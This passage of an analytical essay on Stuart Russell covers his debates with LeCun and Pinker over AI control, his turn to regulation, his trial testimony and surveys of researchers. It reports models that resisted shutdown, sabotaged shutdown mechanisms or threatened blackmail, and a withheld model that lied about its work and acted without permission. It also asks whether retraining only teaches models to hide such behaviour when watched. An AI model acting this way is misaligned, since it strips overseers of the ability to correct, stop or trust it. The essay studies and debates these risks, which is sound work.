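LeCun objected that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell was delighted, and asked why it had stopped if not because clicks were the wrong objective. He argued that Facebook's platform, though not super-intelligent, was extremely powerful, and that its designers had given it the kind of objective that LeCun said only stupid people would choose. LeCun found the story "unremarkable", saying that bad side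 effects had emerged and the company had taken measures to correct them.

The episode supports both of them, because competent people did release a powerful system with a bad objective, and then they changed it. Russell admitted that they had fortunately been able to, though he assumed that the system was still optimising a fixed objective. He was less fair when he retold the story to Pinker the next year. He said LeCun had explained that Facebook dropped clicks "because it was the incorrect objective", but in the thread Russell had asked why and given that answer himself.

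LeCun also wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered with the example of climate change. Nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but they maximise profit, and by his account they foresaw global warming five decades ago and outwitted the rest of the human race. The example supports his case because plenty of people could see the harm and still couldn't correct it. Pinker gave a simpler explanation when Russell tried the example on him: people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. If that is the main reason, the companies didn't need superhuman cunning to keep selling fossil fuels.

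### What each side conceded

Towards the end, LeCun listed what he thought they might agree on. People can't predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so they must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. There should also be an easy way to teach a machine the finer points, much as adults teach children. He thought they perhaps still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine whose bad objective people "somehow" couldn't modify.

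LeCun expected machines to be much easier to correct than people or companies, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, whereas laws can only add rewards and punishments from outside. That argument is strong if the machine doesn't prevent the rewrite. But a robot whose only objective is coffee has the same reason to prevent a rewrite as to prevent a shutdown, since either could mean less coffee. Bostrom had made this point in 2003, but oddly, Russell didn't use it in the thread.

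Bengio came closest when he said he couldn't rule out machines that would foil attempts to set their objectives. LeCun suggested using equally powerful machines to set those objectives, much as in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network produces images and a second judges whether they look real. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased. If researchers train the first network against a judge that never changes, it ends up producing one kind of image over and over. So a learned objective also has gaps that a strong optimiser will find.

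Zador conceded that value alignment was important and unsolved, though he thought killer robots a distraction from more serious issues. Russell conceded very little. Bengio thought it reasonable to expect a solution eventually, and suggested that LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance of one while Russell wasn't, though none of them had given that figure. Bengio liked Russell's idea of machines that are uncertain about their objectives, but he also worried that someone greedy for power would release dangerous AI whatever safeguards existed.

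LeCun doesn't seem to have changed his mind. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still uses him as the example of an expert who puts the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at effectively zero.

### Models that resist shutdown

In 2019 LeCun also argued that the dispute was premature. He wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained each one in advance, and it then carried out its task without regard to any objective. Until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an autonomous machine, he wrote, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell thought it was clear even without a design that a better optimiser with the wrong objective would do more damage.

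Researchers can now test this by giving a language model a task and threatening to switch it off. EA Crux Project's *Instrumental Convergence*, a summary of other people's research, lists tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism or threatened blackmail, and one model that resisted shutdown more than 90% of the time. As far as anyone knows, no developer deliberately built a survival instinct into these models, so LeCun's claim that machines won't have one unless people put it there looks wrong.

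Russell's explanation may still not be the right one. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people and fictional robots trying to stay alive, so a model may be imitating them instead of reasoning that it can't finish its task if it is shut down. Varying the task could help distinguish the two explanations. If Russell is right, resistance should be strongest when a shutdown would interrupt unfinished work and should mostly disappear once the work is done, as LeCun said of the coffee robot. Resistance imitated from human writing need not follow that pattern.

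The tests were also staged, and the developers could still retrain the models afterwards, as LeCun said people would. The tests don't show whether retraining removes the behaviour or only teaches a model to avoid it when someone is watching.

### Pinker and the culture of safety

Pinker isn't an AI researcher, but he developed the case about sensible designers more fully than anyone in the field. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he called the disaster scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine but idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. He also pointed out that Western societies have cut death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents by more than 95% since the early twentieth century, and he saw no reason why engineers should suddenly stop caring about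 safety.

Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things could fail, so it can't be a reason to keep quiet. He compared keeping quiet to the conduct of the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening. He could have added that Pinker's figures come from technologies whose accidents people survived and learned from. Car makers, for example, had many crashes to study before they fitted seat belts.

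When the two met in 2020, Pinker said even stupid artefacts have more than one goal. A car has to get from A to B, but it also has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Russell called this a red herring, because any number of goals combine into a single ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will leave things out. No list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, since nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

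Pinker wanted engineers to "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control of anything. Russell answered that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a flaw in its multiplication (the flaw was actually in division). Testing a superhuman machine properly would mean simulating the whole world and everything the machine might do in it.

Pinker also denied that an intelligent system must try to survive. A bee dies when it stings, because it evolved to protect the colony rather than itself. But this fits Russell's argument rather well. The coffee robot would protect itself only so that it could deliver the coffee, and would sacrifice itself if that got the coffee delivered.

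A better objection was that if people are too unpredictable for engineers to foresee every failure, they are also too unpredictable for a machine to outsmart them flawlessly. Russell agreed that some of the powers people imagine machines having are nonsense, such as predicting a person's whole life a century ahead. But a machine doesn't need to be flawless to beat people. It only needs to be better than they are.

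Russell and Pinker drew opposite lessons from nuclear power. Russell thought the industry had lost most of its benefits by paying too little attention to risk. In the two decades after 1990, the world added new capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. Pinker thought fear of nuclear power had done more harm than the accidents, because countries that gave it up burned fossil fuels instead. Both could be true, since the accidents caused the fear. But if Pinker was right, public warnings about AI could also do harm, which Russell rarely considered.

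By the end, Pinker and Russell were closer than their reputations suggest. Pinker conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of the AI community. Russell said he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and either solve the problem or restrict the technology. This is consistent with his later claim that the standard model makes loss of control almost inevitable, because he was predicting that people would abandon that model or stop in time. Pinker expected ordinary engineering to solve the problem without talk of extinction, and he wanted people to worry instead about climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

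### Tribalism

Russell suspected that colleagues resisted him out of "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against anything that looked like an attack. In his 2019 article he listed objections he had read or heard at conferences, for example that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. He found it even odder that the AI100 panel defended AI by saying it would never succeed.

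Some of what they said does fit the tribalism explanation. Etzioni compared people who feared AI to the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms, and Mark Zuckerberg said that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars. Russell answered that nuclear safety engineers aren't against electricity. But tribalism is a claim about motives, and Russell had rightly objected when Etzioni attributed the other side's concerns to ignorance. Tribalism also doesn't explain why Pinker, who had no field to defend, made almost the same arguments as LeCun. LeCun and Etzioni had even signed the 2015 open letter.

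Many of the researchers who never joined these debates had probably never heard the argument that Russell thought was too obvious to dispute. EA Crux Project reports that only 21% of AI experts were familiar with the term "instrumental convergence", though some of the others may have known the idea under another name.

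## Why did he turn from persuading researchers to seeking regulation?

In November 2014 Russell wrote in his comment for Edge that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic AI research, and that such regulation seemed "both infeasible and misdirected" given how much good AI might do. He wanted the field to change its own goals instead. FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, reposted the comment as a description of its own position. By June 2026 Russell wanted governments to license the most advanced AI systems before companies build them.

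Russell had ruled out regulation only for basic research, so seeking it later wasn't quite a reversal. Two months after ruling that out, he allowed in Puerto Rico that the world might need a global system of regulation. But in 2014 he could still hope that persuading AI researchers would change the machines they built. That assumed researchers decided what to build, and by 2023 a few companies were deciding.

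### Killer robots

Before he sought regulation of superhuman AI, Russell campaigned for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Henshall reports that Russell became a vocal advocate of a ban after Human Rights Watch emailed him in 2013.

An autonomous weapon, unlike the machines in the control problem, can cause a catastrophe while doing exactly what its owner wants, and it doesn't need to be superintelligent. Russell worries most about how many weapons a few people could launch. If every weapon needs someone to aim it, a massacre takes a lot of people, and some of them may refuse. Software that does the aiming removes that limit. He told the journalist Danny Fortson that "two guys in a truck" could launch such weapons by the million. A million 50-gram drones would weigh 50 tonnes and need more than one truck, but a few people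 could still launch them. The attackers could also program the swarm to target people by skin colour or political affiliation.

In July 2015, at IJCAI in Buenos Aires, Russell helped launch an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The letter warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons, an arms race was virtually inevitable. The weapons would then become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they need no rare materials and anyone could mass-produce them. The letter also warned of a public backlash against AI, appealing to the signers' self-interest as Russell had when he argued about superintelligence.

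Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed, including Horvitz and LeCun, who never accepted Russell's fears about superintelligence. They could support a weapons ban without agreeing that the foundations of their field were wrong, and they could point to the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

Two years later Russell turned from researchers to the public and diplomats. He and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film in which palm-sized drones carrying explosives hunt down student protesters and congressmen. Russell told Fortson that the Swiss defence department built such a drone after seeing the film, to find out whether it could. Fortson found it ironic that Russell, who refuses interviews unless the newspaper promises not to illustrate them with a Terminator, had made a film about killer robots.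 Russell could fairly answer that his drones used technology that already existed. His claim that autonomous weapons are "much more dangerous than nuclear weapons" is harder to defend, because a large nuclear war could kill billions of people, even though autonomous weapons are cheaper and easier to hide.

The campaign got attention but didn't produce a treaty. Countries began discussing these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014, and ten years later they still hadn't agreed on a binding ban. Even AAAI wouldn't take a position, as Russell complained in 2020. Many of his colleagues agreed with him on this question, so he had already seen how little agreement among researchers achieved by itself.

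### Out of office

In 2019 Russell was still counting on persuasion to change how people build AI. He told Fortson he expected some resistance from colleagues, but guessed that in ten years they would say they had always agreed with him.

Within four years he was much less hopeful. In May 2023 CNN asked him whether it was still possible to build AI on his principles. He said the work had moved "quite slowly", and that any practical systems it produced would still have to compete in the marketplace. He cited estimates that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on this, while tens of billions of dollars went into the usual approach. Given that imbalance, convincing his colleagues would have made little difference.

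OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave Russell an audience in governments as well. Air Mail wrote in August 2026 that "no one much listened" to him before then. That is a reasonable description of governments, but it is unfair to the researchers who signed the 2015 letter on robust and beneficial AI.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't pause. Russell was one of the first to sign, though he told CNN he hadn't been involved in writing it. He said on a World Economic Forum podcast that the technology was moving fast and governments slowly, so a pause would let regulation catch up.

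No major laboratory announced a pause because of the letter. Musk signed it and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. The letter failed as a request to companies, which is some evidence for Russell's later view that companies won't stop unless someone makes them.

He judged it by its effect on governments instead. In *Human Compatible*, aliens who announce their arrival get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. "At the end of March," he told Henshall, "humanity returned to the office." He also said he had become more pessimistic about the technology, because real general-purpose AI now seemed more likely to arrive before anyone worked out how to make it safe. But on balance he was more optimistic than ten years earlier, because governments had become receptive. These two views largely explain why he turned to politics.

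### What he asked the Senate for

Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, beside Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Seven companies had made voluntary promises about safety at the White House a few days earlier. Russell wanted binding rules, including these:

- People have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.
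- No algorithm may decide to kill human beings, least of all with nuclear weapons.
- Systems must have a kill switch, which operators must use if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself.
- Companies must withdraw systems that break the rules from the market.

The last rule gives companies a reason to follow the others. Russell told a London technology festival that September that such red lines put "the existential risk on the company", because a company that crosses one endangers itself (Fortune, 2023). A developer that can't explain why its model behaves as it does can't be sure the model won't copy itself, so it would have to find the explanation or risk losing its product. Russell told CNN that just publishing a model's inner workings would achieve little, because the developers don't understand the trillion or so numbers inside it either.

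Russell wanted national agencies, like those for aviation and nuclear power, to enforce the rules, so that Congress wouldn't have to debate the details of language models. The agencies would also need to coordinate, or developers would move to whichever country had the laxest rules, as companies already do to avoid tax. Even coordinated regulation wouldn't stop a criminal from building dangerous AI in secret, so Russell proposed redesigning computers to run only programs they recognise as safe, instead of everything except known viruses. He admitted that this would be a big change to the whole digital world. It would also give somebody the power to decide what every computer may run, a danger he didn't discuss in the interview.

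Red lines are more practical than Russell's research programme, because nobody has to define what people value to forbid a machine to copy itself. But they resemble the safeguards that LeCun proposed in 2019, which Russell rejected because designers can't foresee every way around them. A law against copying and hacking will leave gaps too. The best defence of red lines is their effect on developers. To prove that its machine will never copy itself, a company needs a degree of understanding and control that should also help with dangers the red lines don't cover. Most of this benefit disappears if regulators accept a few passed tests as proof.

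### A race that nobody can leave

Russell says that the heads of AI companies have told him they would like to stop. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he says they don't because investors would fire any of them who held back a new system until the company had solved the control problem, and other companies would carry on. In *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, an interview with Russell, Faggella compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma.

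Suppose two companies each choose whether to pause or race, with these payoffs to the first:

| First company's choice | Second company pauses | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the second company does, the first gets 1 more by racing than by pausing. The same is true of the second, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. Now suppose a government imposes a fine of 2 on any company that races. Racing then yields 2 or −1, while pausing still yields 3 or 0, so pausing is better in both cases. Explaining the table to the companies wouldn't change their choices, because they already understand it.

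This is the strongest reason for Russell to prefer regulation to persuasion, but it doesn't quite fit what the company heads say. According to Russell, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else agreed to. In the table, a company does best by racing while the other pauses. If Amodei and Hassabis mean what they say, they would rather pause together than race alone, and an agreement might be enough without fines, as long as each could check that the other was keeping it. If they don't mean it, they risk nothing by saying so, since they know everyone else won't agree.

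Russell also relies on private remarks that nobody can check. Around the time of India's AI summit in February 2026, he told NDTV that one unnamed company head thought a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best case because it would make governments regulate. The same month he accused technology executives of playing Russian roulette with humanity (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). He gave slightly firmer evidence under oath in a December 2025 deposition, when he said Hassabis had told him the companies were in a race they couldn't pull out of, as quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

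### A society or a campaign?

Russell is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit on AI in the same city. It met there again a year later.

In some ways it works like a scholarly society. It invites researchers to submit papers and brings together people who study the loss of control with people who study bias and other present harms, two groups that often ignore each other. But at the first conference it also issued a call to action to lawmakers as well as academics, and Russell spoke to NDTV as its president when he appealed to governments to act.

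So it is both, and its name helps explain why. AAAI's members disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all. An association for safe and ethical AI can take positions much more easily because its members have mostly chosen a side by joining. For the same reason, its statements are poor evidence of what AI researchers in general think, and a legislator who wants to know that would learn more from a resolution by AAAI, even a bland one.

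In October 2025 Russell was among the first 800 or so people to sign a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Altman and Amodei didn't sign, according to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), an interview in which Russell said investors wouldn't tolerate anyone having second thoughts.

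Russell said the statement was not a ban in the usual sense but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Still, it would stop companies from developing superintelligence, not only from selling it. That is hard to reconcile with leaving research alone, unless building a superintelligence no longer counts as basic research. He could reasonably argue that it doesn't, because companies now spend billions on trying to build one and nobody did in 2014.

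### What the court heard

On 4 May 2026 Russell testified in Oakland, California, in the trial between Musk and OpenAI. Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, accused Altman, its chief executive, of betraying promises to keep it one. Altman accused Musk of trying to hold back a competitor. In *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers paid Russell $5,000 an hour. He was their only expert witness, and his job, according to *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*, was to give background on AI and establish that it is dangerous enough to worry about.

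Russell told the jury that the dangers of AI included racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and chatbots that draw some users into psychosis. He said the first company to develop artificial general intelligence would have a very big and growing advantage over the rest, and that the winner-take-all struggle to get there first itself threatened humanity.

Before the jury came in, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She also remarked that Musk was creating a company in exactly the same field despite the risks he described. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) concluded that Russell had given Musk's side its clearest technical warning but hadn't answered the central legal question. An AI expert could hardly have answered it, since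 the dispute was about what the founders had promised each other.

In the deposition, the lawyers asked Russell whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction. He called it the right question. He said he didn't know where the widely quoted figures came from, including a 25% estimate he attributed to the economist Daron Acemoglu, and that the risk is very hard to estimate because nobody understands how these systems work. He did offer a limit on the risk he thought people would accept, about one in 100 million per year, which is comparable to the background risk from asteroids.

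With eight billion people alive, that limit corresponds to an average of 80 deaths a year. A 10% chance of extinction spread over ten years is about 1% a year, a million times higher. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a thousand times the limit. But the comparison is only meaningful if the experts' guesses have some sound basis, and Russell had just said he didn't know what they were based on.

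### Certify or slow down?

In June 2026 Russell warned in the German press that humanity was losing control of AI (*KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit*, 2026). Later that month he wrote in the *Guardian* that the most advanced AI, like a nuclear power station, should need a licence and meet minimum safety standards before anyone builds or releases it. According to AInauten's summary of the article, he also wrote that on 12 June the White House restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models on security grounds, and that Anthropic shut both down entirely. So governments can sometimes act fast enough when they see a threat to national security, despite the old objection that they can't.

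In September a company head, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. He compared this to the safety car in Formula 1, which slows the race in dangerous conditions without stopping it. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him.

Russell thought the comparison was wrong, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian account of his reply. A new airliner enters service when it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. Amodei's plan reminded him of Boeing releasing a new plane every year and hoping there would be time to finish testing. Russell found common ground in one passage, where Amodei wrote that a model reaching a given level of ability should need certificates that it meets given safety criteria. Russell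 regarded that as the red lines he had long been asking for.

Russell was a little hard on Amodei, since he had himself defended the 2023 pause as a way to gain time. But Russell had wanted time to write rules, while Amodei wanted it mainly for safety work, with rules as one part of the plan. The difference matters if the research takes longer than expected, because a slowdown ends at some point even if no one has solved the problem, while a certification rule would keep a machine in the laboratory until it is certified.

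Russell's comparison is weakest on how to certify safety. Engineers can run a jet engine for thousands of hours and count its failures, but no amount of testing could show that a superhuman machine has less than a one in 100 million chance per year of escaping control. Only something close to a mathematical proof could, and nobody can yet prove such things about language models. A strict version of his rule would therefore keep superhuman systems off the market for as long as developers build them the way they do now. Russell accepts this, and says that humanity has the right to stop an unacceptably dangerous technology, however many trillions people have invested in it. The rule would also help his own research, because provably beneficial AI would no longer have to compete with cheaper systems that nobody can prove safe.

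In late September, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was more capable than its predecessors but more deceptive. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it would go ahead with tasks without permission. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

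The decision counts slightly against his view that companies can't hold back on their own, since no law required it. But an agent that lies about its work is a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to withhold it. OpenAI was also already working on models that it expected to be even more capable.

In the October interview, Russell repeated the idea behind assistance games, though the headline makes it sound as if he had given up. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said people assume the only solution is a perfectly aligned machine that knows exactly what they want, which he called unattainable. He had first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it, but his own textbook already teaches it to students around the world.

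### Does campaigning cost him credibility?

Politicians listen to Russell because he is a scientist, but each campaign gives them a reason to see him as a campaigner instead. In 2014 he could present the control problem as a neutral technical question. By 2026 he had made a frightening film, signed a call for a prohibition and led an association that lobbies governments. He had also been paid to give evidence for a billionaire who owned one of the competing companies and whose money had helped to fund his research in 2015. None of this weakens his arguments, but most people can't check them and have to rely on how far they trust him.

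He also now speaks on subjects outside his expertise. He is an expert on whether anyone can show that a given kind of machine is safe, but he has no special expertise in whether the first company to build general AI would dominate the others, what risk of death the public would accept, or how a weapons treaty would work. When he told the court about winner-take-all competition, his technical reputation lent weight to an economic claim.

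On the other side, some of the people he most needed to persuade already seem to agree with him. Amodei and Altman both signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and both went on building more powerful systems. If the heads of the leading companies can accept the danger and carry on, convincing another thousand professors seems unlikely to stop them. A scientist also gets little use from his credibility if he protects it by never asking for anything.

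That reply shows that persuasion isn't enough, but Russell still needs it. President Trump dismissed fears of catastrophe as "fake" in September 2026 and said that regulation would help China. Politicians who want to ignore Russell can do so more easily while prominent researchers disagree in public, because they can quote LeCun. Russell therefore needs his colleagues' support for the political campaign almost as much as he needed it for the scientific one. The political campaign is probably worth some loss of credibility, but he could lose less by leaving the economics to economists and not taking fees from people in the race.

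## Did his standing make the concern respectable among researchers?

Between 2009 and 2025 AAAI went from playing down the risk of losing control of AI to giving Russell a prize for his work on it. Crediting him with the change means claiming that researchers came to take the concern more seriously, that Russell helped bring this about, and that his standing persuaded people whom the argument alone had not. The evidence is weaker for each successive claim. Surveys show that opinion changed, though not quite in the way Russell wanted. Some researchers' actions and statements suggest that he influenced them, but nobody has tested whether his standing made a difference.

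### What conference authors think of his argument

Open letters are poor evidence of what a field thinks, because people choose whether to sign. Surveying everyone who has published at a particular conference is better. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, has led a series of such surveys, which include questions about Russell's argument. Participants read an extract from his 2014 comment for Edge, with its two premises, its point about the variables an objective leaves out, and its comparison with King Midas. They then say whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today, and how hard the problem is. A Slate Star Codex post described the question about importance as the survey's most direct test of whether researchers were concerned.

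For the first survey, in May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from the two main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 (21%) replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Grace's team contacted about 4,271 authors from the same conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they added four more venues, including AAAI and IJCAI, and paid participants $50 each. That October, 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working email addresses (15%) replied. Everyone got a random selection of the questions, so only 1,322 rated the importance of Russell's problem in 2023.

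| Does the argument point at an important problem? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Yes, a very important problem | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |

The share who called the problem at least very important rose from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022, then fell to 54%. If about half the participants in each round were asked this question, as in 2023, the rise is too large to be due to chance, but the later fall could easily be. The share choosing the top answer fell from 21% to 13%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

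Participants chose from the same five answers in all three rounds, so a change in wording does not explain the rise. Grace and colleagues' 2017 paper prints the fourth answer as "an important problem", but in the questionnaire, available as AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, it was already "a very important problem".

They changed their minds even more about whether to work on the problem now:

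| Compared with other problems in AI, working on this one today is | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less valuable | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Less valuable | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| More valuable | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% | 9% |

In 2016, 63% of respondents thought work on Russell's problem was less valuable than other AI research, which was roughly Andrew Ng's position. By 2023 only 30% did, and 31% thought it was more valuable. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents still did not generally rate it above other work. But a topic can be respectable without being rated above others, and most respondents had come to see this one as an ordinary research problem, though a hard one. The share who thought it harder than other problems in AI rose from 33% in 2016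 to 57% in both later rounds.

### More respectable, but no more frightening

Russell wanted his colleagues to treat loss of control as possibly the most important question facing humanity. The surveys give little sign that researchers came to fear it more. Participants also estimated the chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5% in all three rounds. The average rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022, then fell back to 9% in 2023.

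Part of the explanation is that people asked about Russell's argument can agree with it for modest reasons. A researcher who has watched a program score points by exploiting a bug in a game knows that machines do what their objectives reward. She might well call this a very important problem without expecting any machine to resist being switched off.

Other answers suggest that many participants accepted only half of the argument. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that at least some leading AI systems might have in 2043. More than 82% of respondents thought it likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, which is close to Russell's warning about badly chosen objectives. Taking actions to gain power, his second premise, was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not. The possible harms over the next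 thirty years that worried participants most were misinformation, manipulation of public opinion, dangerous groups making weapons such as engineered viruses, authoritarian control and inequality. All five involve people's use of AI or its effects on the economy, rather than machines escaping control.

About 55% also said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. They may have been thinking of the public rather than Russell. Almost the same share called Russell's problem very important, so plenty of researchers can respect the problem while thinking the alarm about it is mostly confused.

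The same mixture appears in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey by Severin Field. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. And 35% thought people can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, a claim Russell had disputed for more than ten years.

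Leading researchers may have been privately worried before Russell said anything. Bostrom surveyed the most-cited AI researchers in the spring of 2013, a few months before the Beijing panel, and Russell later cited their worried answers against Etzioni. Only 29 people replied, but if they were at all typical, Russell's task was less to persuade his colleagues that AI could go wrong than to make it normal to say so and to work on it. Consistent with this, the share of conference authors who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from just under half in 2016 to about 70% in 2022 and 2023, while their estimates of the likelihood of disaster ended where they had started.

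### Can the surveys be trusted?

About five-sixths of the people Grace's team contacted in 2023 did not reply, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to spend fifteen minutes answering questions about it. The surveyors weren't neutral. In 2016 Grace and John Salvatier listed MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, as their affiliation. Allan Dafoe, another member of the team, and Russell wrote the reply to Etzioni together that autumn.

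In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace answers most of the complaints. The invitations didn't mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Those who had barely thought about the social effects of superhuman machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that a committed minority isn't producing the results, though it concerns a different survey question from the one about Russell's argument.

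If researchers who think the problem very important were one and a half times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share in 2023 would be about 44%, not the reported 54%. That is a substantial error, but if it was about the same in every round, it would not have caused the rise since 2016.

The surveys are a better guide than Etzioni's poll, which had no question about danger. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, and in the FAQ, written in 2025, she said its results were coming soon.

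### Who says that he moved them?

Few senior researchers have explained in public what changed their minds. Judea Pearl's endorsement of *Human Compatible* is the clearest statement in Russell's favour, but Pearl was an old intellectual ally. The course that drew Jaime Fernández Fisac into safety research is probably better evidence, since students take courses for many reasons and need not already agree with the teacher. Rohin Shah's story counts against Russell's influence, because Shah was already convinced when he joined CHAI.

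The most important cases are Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three best-known pioneers of deep learning. Both signed Russell's open letter in January 2015, and in 2023 both became leading voices on the danger of AI.

Bengio knew Russell's argument well by then. He had endorsed the book and taken part in the 2019 Facebook debate, but he carried on with his research much as before. Bengio has said he changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT came out, when he saw how far language models had advanced and began to think about his grandchild's future. He then signed the letter calling for a pause and turned most of his work towards safety.

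Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. He gave two reasons for concern, neither of which came from Russell. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. He also came to believe that digital networks have an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of the same network can each learn something different and share it all at once, whereas people have to teach each other slowly through language.

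So the argument was available to both men for years before they acted on it, and progress in AI moved them to act. Russell still mattered, at least to Bengio. When ChatGPT alarmed Bengio, he had already read an explanation of why a capable machine might be dangerous, in a book by a colleague he respected. Rapid progress seems to have had much the same effect on Russell himself in 2013.

Yann LeCun, the third pioneer, saw the same language models arrive and still disagrees with Russell. Neither ChatGPT nor his peers' respect for Russell was enough to persuade everyone.

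### Prizes

The field's own societies have honoured Russell since he began his campaign, but the two main awards are evidence of different things. The 2022 IJCAI award was for his older technical work, so it doesn't show that his colleagues agreed with his warnings, but it does show that they still respected him after nine years of them. Researchers who stayed silent may have feared losing that respect if they spoke up.

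AAAI's 2025 award is much more relevant, because it shows that at least one committee of his peers believed that AI safety deserved a prize and that Russell had helped to build the field. But the award came almost two years after Hinton and Bengio spoke out. By then, honouring work on safety took little courage, and the committee may have been rewarding Russell for a change that others had brought about.

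### Other explanations

Hawking, Bostrom, Musk and Russell all raised the alarm in 2014 and 2015, so their effects are hard to separate. They also promoted each other's work. Musk, for example, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers. As Slate Star Codex noted, the Russell extract in the surveys is basically the standard argument of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so even people who agreed with it under Russell's name may have first met it elsewhere.

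Celebrity support may also have put off many researchers, because warnings about the end of humanity from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk could have sounded like more of the science fiction that Russell blamed for keeping them away from the issue.

The survey dates offer some help with what happened later:

| Period | What happened | At least very important, at the end | At least as valuable as other work, at the end |
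|---|---|---|---|
| Up to mid-2016 | Hawking's article, Bostrom's book, the open letter, Musk's grants | 39% | 36% |
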